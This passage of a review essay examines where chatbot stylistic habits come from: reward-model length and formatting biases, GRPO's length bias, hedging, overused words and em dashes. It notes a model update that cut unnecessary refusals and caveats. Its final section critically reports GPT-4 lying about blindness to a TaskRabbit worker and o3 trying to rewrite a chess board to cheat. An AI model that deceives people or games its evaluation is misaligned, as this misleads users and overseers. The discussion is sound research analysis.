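Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) later measured how the bonus changes as replies get longer. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, they trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. The predicted score rose in a nearly straight line up to about 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, they could not distinguish the relation from noise.

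If this pattern is common, the pressure is greatest on short answers. An answer consisting only of the name "Cyril Ramaphosa" would gain a good deal from an added caveat, while a long essay would gain nothing from another paragraph. The thresholds come from one dataset and small models, so they probably differ elsewhere. A bias like this also cannot explain why some replies run to a thousand words.

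Some reward models penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether several reward models scored correct solutions above incorrect ones on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older type of model, did so 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was wordy. Four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, and one of them fell from 81% to 56%. A user who knows only that an assistant went through RLHF therefore cannot infer that its reward model favoured length.

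A correlation between length and score also doesn't show how the score would change if the same content took more or fewer words. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tested this with counterfactual pairs, replies that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. They took about 50,000 comparisons in which the longer reply had won, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the replies at other lengths while keeping their meaning, and checked whether a reward model's choice changed. In 47% of the comparisons, more than half of the rewrites reversed the choice. This share would probably be different in an ordinary sample, because they had selected cases in which length could have been the reason for the choice.

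Kim and colleagues used these pairs to retrain a reward model, then used it to train an assistant. Its replies were 45% shorter than those of an assistant trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model was 37%, compared with 19% for the other assistant.

Their uncorrected run also shows that replies can grow longer for reasons other than the reward. RLHF with the biased reward model hardly changed the average length of replies. The SFT model already wrote replies about 50% longer than the base model's, so in this case the assistant had become wordy by imitating examples.

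Other corrections have shortened replies with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward model to give scores unrelated to the length bonus they had measured. When the rejected reply was longer, the larger of their two reward models agreed with annotators 67% of the time, up from 59%. Agreement fell from 80% to 71% when the preferred reply was longer, and by about 2 points overall. When they used the corrected model to pick the best of eight replies, the chosen replies were shorter and still won more comparisons.

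*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can improve without writing longer replies. Ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average reply length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of user requests. Training with a reward rescaled to counter length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

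*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward redirects training pressure to other biases. For example, an assistant no longer rewarded for length might be rewarded for lists instead. If a company shortens its assistant's replies and a new mannerism appears, a user could easily mistake it for a tactic.

### How a training formula can lengthen wrong answers

A reward model's bias toward long answers cannot explain the length of every model's output. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, on problems whose answers a program could check. Annotators' preference for detail therefore played no part in the reward, yet the model's replies grew steadily longer during training. Many observers concluded that it was learning to think for longer and to reflect on and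 check its own work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ replies. The checker gives each reply a reward $R_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a reply did than the rest of its group:

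$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more likely and those of replies with a negative advantage less likely. If one leaves out a limit on the size of each step, the objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,\ell_i}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens in reply $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability. The length bias comes from dividing by $\ell_i$. This spreads the advantage evenly over the reply, so each token has a weight of $A_i/\ell_i$, apart from the constant $1/G$.

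Suppose half of the replies to a question are correct. The mean reward is then 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives correct replies an advantage of 1 and wrong ones an advantage of -1. The weight of each token depends on the length of the reply:

| | 100-token reply | 400-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong answer | -0.01 | -0.0025 |

When training divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, it pushes down each token of an answer four times as long only a quarter as hard. Over many updates, short errors should become rare faster than long ones, so the remaining errors tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

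Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, although the published PPO formula does not contain it. They speculate that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every block of text has the same length and the division therefore favours none of them. If so, a model's long-winded errors could be partly an unintended effect of that code.

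### Growing length and the "aha moment"

To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by each reply's length and by the standard deviation. Under the corrected objective, which they call Dr. GRPO, a token in a wrong answer has the same weight however long the answer is. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics, once with each objective.

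In both runs, replies at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement slowed, while under the corrected objective they then grew less sharply. On benchmark problems, the corrected model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and it reasoned about as well.

The claim that the model learned to think longer is therefore partly right. Replies still grew early in training after the formula was corrected, and longer working probably did help the model reach correct answers. Much of the later growth came from the original formula. But even the early growth is not evidence that the model chose to think longer, since training may simply have favoured long replies because they had succeeded before. A model that chose to think longer would have to adjust its length to how much more work was likely to help.

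DeepSeek's "aha moment" raises a similar problem. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's replies began to include passages where it seemed to stop, notice a mistake and start again. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model that DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", so later training made an existing way of writing more frequent.

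The frequency of such passages did not reliably correlate with accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero either. This is only weak evidence that the passages are useless, since a model might check its work most often on the problems it finds hardest. Still, the word "wait" doesn't prove that the model usefully rechecked its work.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues go further in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) and argue that the longer replies are a side effect that people have misread as learning to reason. They trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, the average wrong answer first got shorter and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that trained the model to imitate its correct answers and discouraged its wrong ones. Wrong answers did not get longer when they trained the model only on its correct answers.

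This fits the idea that replies grow longer because of how training treats errors. But the model trained only on correct answers also solved fewer puzzles (54%, compared with 71% under GRPO), so the comparison cannot show that all the extra length was useless.

The length bias in GRPO itself may often be small. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe its impact on training as "not very significant". They attribute this to correct and wrong replies usually having balanced influence. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the pressure towards short correct answers can offset much of the pressure towards long wrong ones.

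The balance fails in a related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), where the bias makes replies shorter. All such methods ignore updates that would change the model too much in one step. GRPO does this token by token, while GSPO discards whole replies. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, GSPO discards more wrong replies than correct ones in practice. The correct replies then dominate, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

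Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping the data, the reward and everything else constant. Replies grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, so the difference must have come from the methods' formulas. When the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, replies grew longer even under GSPO.

It is still unknown how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in reply length came from the formula. The models in these tests were all much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, and the balance between correct and wrong replies changes with the difficulty of the problems. The experiments do establish that replies can lengthen or shorten for reasons unrelated to how much thought a problem needs.

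### When a long answer is the better one

The extra text in a longer answer is often useful, so a preference for length is not necessarily a bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may reasonably prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that they sometimes ask for them. If annotators choose a longer explanation because it includes evidence that the shorter one leaves out, a reward model that favours it is working as intended.

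Correcting for length in the same way on every question can therefore make a reward model less accurate. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", which calls for some length, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which needs only a direct answer. When they applied two existing corrections to reward models trained on WebGPT, the error rate on comparisons they classed as length-sensitive rose from 19% to about 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with one correction and 58% with the other.

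Bu and colleagues' own method estimates from the question how much length should count. It raised overall accuracy slightly, to 63%, and an assistant trained with it wrote replies averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected version. However, they classed comparisons as length-sensitive from the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies, without separately judging what each question needed, so some of the preferences they tried to preserve may have been biased.

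Length can also help a model reach the right answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected GSPO by multiplying each reply's contribution by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. The replies became at least 50% longer, and the models solved more problems. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the larger model's score rose from 76.7% to 83.6%. A model that writes out its working can use each step to produce the next, so shortening the reply can leave it with less computation for solving the problem.

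Yet some models write more reasoning than they need. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, noticed that GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if every reply to it is correct, because all the advantages are zero. They added a reward for relative brevity on such problems, and the models then reasoned more briefly with no loss of overall performance.

To tell if a reply is padded, someone has to check whether a shorter one could convey the same content or, for a reasoning model, reach the same answer, because a word count alone cannot show this.

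### Padding as a sign of uncertainty

Unnecessary words can still be informative. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied what they call verbosity compensation, in which a model told to be concise gives a reply it could have shortened without losing information. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were one to three tokens long, told them to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

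All the models gave verbose replies on all five datasets. The average rate of verbose replies ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to 74% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 at 50%. Some replies repeated the question or gave more detail or formatting than necessary. Others avoided committing to one answer. One reply to a question about the size of a dataset was "It is very large", when the correct answer was 3,029. Another reply listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

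The verbose replies were also less accurate. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, recall (the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply) was 27.61 percentage points higher for concise replies. Recall does not penalise extra words, so if anything it should have favoured the longer replies.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how uncertain the models were. For open models, they measured the probability each model assigned to its own text, and for closed models, how much repeated answers to the same question differed. Verbose replies were associated with greater uncertainty on all five datasets.

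The link between uncertainty and wordiness is a correlation, and difficult questions could cause both. The definition of verbosity is also strict, since a complete sentence of five words counts as verbose. The results may not apply to an assistant that writes six paragraphs when nobody has asked it to be brief.

The term "compensation" suggests a purpose. Zhang and colleagues compare the behaviour to human hesitation and describe lists of answers as attempts to cover the correct one. If a model lists answers for that reason, it should stop when it has reason to expect that only the first will count, but they did not test this.

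Next-token prediction could explain the longer replies more simply, because it doesn't require the model to represent its own uncertainty or want to reveal it. A model that gives one short answer a probability of 90% will usually write that answer and stop. If it gives five answers 10% each, half of the probability is left for other continuations that lengthen the reply, such as repeating the question or naming a broad category.

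Padding in a reply can be a sign that a model is uncertain, even if the model doesn't mean to convey that. Grice distinguished this kind of meaning, as in "those spots mean measles", from what speakers mean. Readers may well misinterpret the sign, since people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more.

How strongly padding indicates that a model is unsure depends on how often the model also pads when it is sure. Suppose a model is unsure about 30% of questions, and pads 60% of its replies when unsure and 40% when sure. A padded reply then raises the probability that the model is unsure from 30% to 39%. If training with a biased reward model later makes it pad 90% of its replies in both cases, a padded reply leaves that probability at 30%.

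## Formatting, hedges and stock phrases: what is known about their sources

Long replies tend to have other features, such as lists, technical terms or a few words of agreement, so a reward model that seems to favour length may be responding to one of these instead. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness separately. Readers can easily attribute a motive to most of these features. A list looks like an attempt to seem thorough, jargon like an attempt to seem expert, and vagueness like evasion.

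### Lists and bold text

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for each feature. They had a language model rewrite a GPT-4o reply to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. Because rewriting can also cause unintended changes, they had the model rewrite the result again without the exaggeration, then compared the two rewrites. Any side effects of rewriting should then appear in both.

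For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges chose between the same kinds of replies. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the exaggerated version of pair $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $h_i$ record the choice of most people in the same way. The two measures are then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

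Skew is how often the model prefers the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. High skew is not a fault if people share the preference.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. That rate alone doesn't show a bias, because people preferred that version about as often. The reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness.

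The study's main correlations obscure this difference because they are averages over all five features. Having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and -0.12 with people's. These averages suggest that models favor features people dislike, which fits jargon and vagueness much better than lists.

The reward models may have learned from their training data to favour lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, annotators chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score lead of about 0.64, nearly three times the lead for longer replies in WebGPT. Some of the lead for structured replies may reflect better content, because the replies also differed in other ways.

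Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced the effect from the comparisons to an assistant's replies. They trained a reward model on a preference dataset after removing every comparison that contained a list. When tested on 200 pairs of replies that differed only in list formatting, the model was almost neutral, choosing the list 51% of the time. They then added a small number of comparisons in which the version with the list always won. They did the same with bold text.

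| Biased comparisons added | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had about 71,600 comparisons before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 comparisons, which was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with the biased reward models, it used lists and bold text more often, although it had already used both often.

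This is good experimental evidence that a preference for formatting can pass from comparison data to a model's replies. It probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary data, because the two replies in each added comparison differed only in formatting, and the comparison always favoured the formatted one. Real votes are less consistent. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two models, 39% of the winning replies contained a list, against 32% of the losing ones.

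Some of the pressure towards formatting comes from AI judges rather than people. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged, bold text appeared in 43% of winning replies and 17% of losing ones. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the study, relies on GPT-4's judgements, so a model trained on it could learn preferences that no human annotator had.

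Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra comparisons in which the reply with the exaggerated feature lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 points for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the correction removed a preference that people shared. Since people often choose lists and training can reproduce that choice, an unrequested list is poor evidence that an assistant wants to look thorough.

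### Three kinds of hedge

The word "hedge" covers habits with different sources, though readers tend to treat every hedge as self-protection. Expressed uncertainty, such as "I am not sure", indicates how far to trust an answer. A safety caveat warns about a use of the answer or explains a limit on the help given. A ritual softener, such as "it's worth noting" or an unprompted reassurance, makes a reply gentler without adding either kind of information. In the GPT-4 reply about South Africa, "as of my last update" expresses uncertainty, while the general remark that political positions can change is closer to a ritual softener.

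Training may well discourage expressed uncertainty. Annotators who react to "I am not sure" as participants did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues would tend to mark such replies down, and a reward model can learn to score replies higher simply for sounding confident. This argument rests on plausible pressures and does not establish the size of any penalty.

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured how often 13 models used "might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps" and "maybe". On average, they used these words at 83% of the rate in a large collection of human text, though one Gemini model reached 134%. These counts are a loose measure of hedging, because the models were writing essays on subjects such as remote work, where they had few doubtful facts to report, and because "could" often expresses something other than doubt. Still, the counts don't support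 the idea that assistants in general use more words of uncertainty than people do.

Vagueness is easy to mistake for caution. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models often preferred vague replies when people did not. A specific reply might state that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version stated that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong, but they did not test this. If they are right, training could make an assistant less likely to admit doubt and more likely to avoid claims that could turn out false. Both habits would look evasive to a reader, but an assistant could have them without aiming to evade.

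Safety caveats depend more visibly on a company's decisions. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model and announced that the new version would give fewer unnecessary refusals, caveats and moralising preambles. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement, compares the old and new models' replies to a question about calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant, the older model, first said it could not help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered a general physics lesson. The new model asked for the arrow's speed, the bow's draw weight and the distance.

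OpenAI describes the preamble as an attempt to explain the model's safety boundaries, though a user might have thought the older model was protecting itself from blame. The company attributes the change to complaints from users, so it treated the amount of caution as something to adjust. The announcement does not report how often caveats appeared before and after the update or identify the training that produced them, so it is better evidence of a product decision than of what caused the caveats.

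Stock phrases used to soften a reply are the least understood of the three. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI called this unhelpful and presented GPT-5.3 Instant's reply as an improvement. The new reply dropped that phrase but still reassured the user, saying that such trouble doesn't usually mean something is wrong with a person and later adding "Not a personal failure." One pair of examples cannot show how common this is.

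A preference for validation could explain part of the habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the general-purpose models they used as judges preferred the more sycophantic reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. An assistant trained on such judgements could become more reassuring than its users want. No experiment has yet linked this preference to particular softeners.

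Counts of softeners can also mislead. Mahapatra reports a rate of zero for "It's worth noting", relative to human text. But the phrase never occurred in the collection used as the baseline for most of the models, so a ratio could not be calculated for them, and the zero doesn't show whether assistants overuse the phrase.

### "Delve", "nuanced" and other favourite words

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced" can make an assistant seem to be trying to sound learned. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a source of this overuse in training. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base model and the finished assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, and had each version continue the text.

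The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is imprecise because 0.6 per million in a text of 2.3 million words means only one or two occurrences. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger, since of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the base model, it also used 813 significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

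The finished assistant had gone through several kinds of further training, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model from comparisons of replies without a separate reward model. To find out whether preferences could be responsible, Juzek and Ward tested whether people like the words in question. They had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They excluded abstracts with any of 21 notorious words, because "delve" had already provoked a backlash.

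The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators. Participants chose the abstract with more of the suspect words in 52.4% of the 4,039 choices that remained after careless responses were removed.

This result is weaker than it first appears. The preference is significant in the main test, which assumes that all choices are independent. But each participant made up to 20 choices, and people differ in their tastes. A second analysis that allows for differences between participants and between pairs gives the same estimate of 52.4%, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. The estimate is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Juzek and Ward treat this analysis as confirmation, but they report a test of whether the estimate differs from zero, when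 the relevant test is whether it differs from 50%.

Even if the 52.4% preference were real, it would leave much to explain. It corresponds to a score lead of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds of a phrase by 2.6 if $\beta$ were 0.1, whereas the rate of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold. Participants also chose the abstract with more suspect words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. They may have noticed the word and disliked it. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also found signs that people react to "delve" differently from other overused words.

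If annotators do prefer such words, the reason is unknown. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may use certain words as a sign of quality, or that annotators' age could matter. Others have proposed that the words are more common in the annotators' own varieties of English, but follow-up work has not supported this. Researchers have measured the increase from base model to assistant, but the claim that annotators' preferences caused it is a reasonable conjecture with some weak experimental support.

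### "Not X but Y"

Chatbots are also notorious for sentences that reject one description and offer a grander one, such as "This isn't a tool, it's a revolution." These sentences often correct a mistake nobody has made, so readers may see them as a lazy attempt to sound insightful. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent in *Not X, but When*. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in 5,285 answers from five commercial models as in human writing. The exact multiples are uncertain because the human writers answered different prompts and used the construction only 38 times.

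Peng and colleagues then asked whether each use served a purpose. Suppose a user reports that a faster processor did not help, and the model explains that the problem is the disk and not the processor. The contrast is useful because the user has a reason to consider the processor. One answer in the study needlessly denied that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was only about finally winning, although nobody had suggested it was. Of 307 uses by models, 46% were useful, 53% were correct but unnecessary, and four were defective. Of 33 human uses, a third were unnecessary.

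Reward models may encourage the habit of writing "not X, but Y". Peng and colleagues reversed the order to "Y, not X", which leaves the content almost unchanged. Where the contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original order, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. Two recent commercial models used as judges favoured the construction just as much where the context gave no reason for it as where it did. Training on such judgements would reward a model for using the construction without teaching it when the contrast is useful.

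The construction also became more frequent during training. In five families of open models, the rate was higher after SFT than in the base model, and it rose again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. In those two families' preference data, the chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction. Yet in ten of the twelve open models, the rate was at most slightly above half the human rate. The rise is therefore best documented in models that mostly do not overuse the construction, while the overuse is in commercial models whose training is private. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish a cause.

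Research on English has found a similar pattern. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found "rather than" about seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. It was even more common in papers that GPT models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. They also cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra's articles used related constructions at roughly 12 times the human rate.

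Two of the researchers labelled individual uses without knowing which year they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, though each would find at least one in about half of the 2026 papers.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that raters and open reward models favour the construction. They conjecture that it could spread despite irritating readers because annotators compare single replies, in which the contrast may seem precise or candid. Readers become annoyed when it recurs across a longer text, and a comparison of two replies cannot capture that annoyance. The same explanation could apply to any phrase that is pleasant once but tiresome when repeated. If it is right, a habit that readers dislike need not come from a model's disregard for them.

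The amount of overuse varies with the kind of writing. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, compared how often three Claude models and human writers used "not X, but Y" and similar forms. The title refers to a classical figure of speech in which speakers correct themselves. In speeches, the models used these forms 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for people. In informal questions and answers, the rates were 1.3 for the models and 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the study's seven comparisons.

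The apparent underuse may also be a measurement error. When Boggia checked a related detector on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model writing were correct, compared with only 17% in human writing. If the English detector makes similar mistakes, the model and human rates in informal answers are about equal, and the gap in speeches is larger than measured. Boggia attributes the habit mainly to promotional writing in the training data and to feedback that rewards emphatic phrasing, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

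### The em dash and Markdown

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of machine writing, and some see them as a literary affectation. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that the habit comes from Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text that is common on programming sites. Markdown often uses dashes and hyphens to mark boundaries between parts of a document. Freeburg suggests that models learn to do the same and carry the habit into ordinary prose as em dashes. Later training then strengthens or weakens it.

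To test the idea, Freeburg had twelve models write essays, first freely and then with an instruction to use flowing prose without Markdown. Four of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, free | With Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even the highest model rates were within the human range.

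The measurements are useful, but they do little to test the proposed origin, because the theory can explain opposite results. Dashes survived a ban on Markdown in GPT-4.1, and Freeburg reasons that the instruction didn't affect them because they are also ordinary punctuation. They vanished under the ban in Claude Opus 4.6, but one could say that it suppressed the habit that produced them. Later training can also account for either high or low rates. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute and suggests testing a model trained on very little Markdown.

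The only direct comparison of a base model with the assistant trained from it is evidence against feedback as a source of em dashes. Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words as a base model and none after further training. Four is a small number, but the further training clearly did not create a dash habit in this case. Other proposed explanations are the many dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books and annotators who associate the dash with educated writing.

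Companies can directly change how often a model uses em dashes. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted their frequency in ChatGPT in response to users' preferences. The number of dashes a given version of ChatGPT produces may therefore reflect a product decision, whatever first introduced them.

Some models also kept using dashes after an explicit ban. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words when told not to use any, down from 11.51. A strong habit that the instruction only partly suppresses explains this at least as well as stubbornness, which a user might suspect, and it is hard to think of a goal the remaining dashes would serve.

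### The dispute over human feedback

Most of these explanations give preferences a large role, but Wu and colleagues consider the mechanism behind overused words unsettled, and Mahapatra disputes that training on preferences is the source of the style at all. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, lists, punctuation and stock phrases, in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. For each feature, Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in human text, then averaged the ratios and compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions.

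| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | -14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF do not cause the divergence from human style. That conclusion is too strong, because three of the four averages more than doubled and a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no difference.

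A single feature can also dominate these averages. In the tuned OLMo model, headings alone contribute about 87 of the 104.6. That model was compared with a different human baseline from the others, one in which headings were roughly 800 times rarer. One extreme ratio makes an average so noisy that a test could easily miss real changes in the other 23 features.

Juzek and Ward studied the same pair of Llama 3.2 3B models as Mahapatra. They tested each word separately in more than two million words from each version, and found hundreds that the assistant used significantly more. Mahapatra tested a single average over a mixed set of features, including headings, semicolons and stock phrases, and found no significant difference. The results are compatible, since training can change how often a model uses many words without clearly changing that average. A larger study by Reinhart and colleagues,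 which Boggia cites, found that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writers in grammar and rhetoric than base models do.

Mahapatra's evidence is still a good reason not to attribute every habit to feedback. The base models were already far from the human baseline, and of all 13 models, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into". It had this habit before annotators compared any of its replies, so their feedback cannot have caused it.

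Mahapatra offers another explanation that requires no goal. The human baseline mixes many kinds of text, including stories, computer code and forum posts, whereas people mostly ask a model to explain or analyse something. Explanatory writing has more headings and lists, so a model that imitated it perfectly would still seem to overuse them, and some of the measured overuse would come from this mismatch. Once a list has begun, each item also makes another likely. This account is plausible for formatting, though Mahapatra has not tested it by changing the proposed causes.

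It explains unnecessary contrasts and favourite words less well. People write explanations too, and Juzek and Ward compared models with human writing of the same kind. Imitation during SFT is another possible source of these habits, since Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more common at that stage in all five model families.

The base model may have inherited habits from older assistants. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* warned that text with these overused words would become training data for later models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, after such text had spread across the web, so its base version may have learned "delve into" partly from chatbots. Feedback given to one company's assistant could thus shape another company's base model. Someone who compared only the second company's models would then wrongly conclude that feedback played no part in the habit.

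## Counting a habit and tracing it to a stage of training

Juzek and Ward's results for Llama differ from Mahapatra's largely because the two studies counted different things. Many claims about assistants' motives aren't based on any count. Someone posts a striking reply, other users recognise the behaviour, and the assistant gets a reputation for flattery or evasion. Wu and colleagues gathered 28 posts and personal reviews of this kind but declined to use them to estimate how common any habit is, because nobody knows how many unremarkable replies went unreported.

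### Why striking examples mislead

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare recent research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people do not want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They warn that anecdotes misled the whole field of ape-language research.

In a famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She seemed to have invented a compound word, but researchers at the time mostly wrote down the signs that impressed them. Without a record of the combinations that made no sense, nobody could tell how often two signs would fit a scene by chance.

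Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for him in the African jungle. He then documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs, and saw on video that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had fooled people in the same way. It seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but it was responding to its trainer's breathing.

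Terrace also proposed a null hypothesis, a more ordinary explanation that the evidence has to rule out before anyone accepts the exciting one. Nim might have learned only that making signs for food or tickling, in any order, brought them sooner. One of Nim's "sentences" had sixteen signs, only five of them different, and amounted to asking repeatedly for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

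Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some claims about AI. In a much-repeated story from the system card, a document released with GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether other hints encouraged the lie.

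They also object to treating any lapse from perfect behaviour as evidence of a motive. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept that this supports the claim that it often cheats. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may simply be bad ones.

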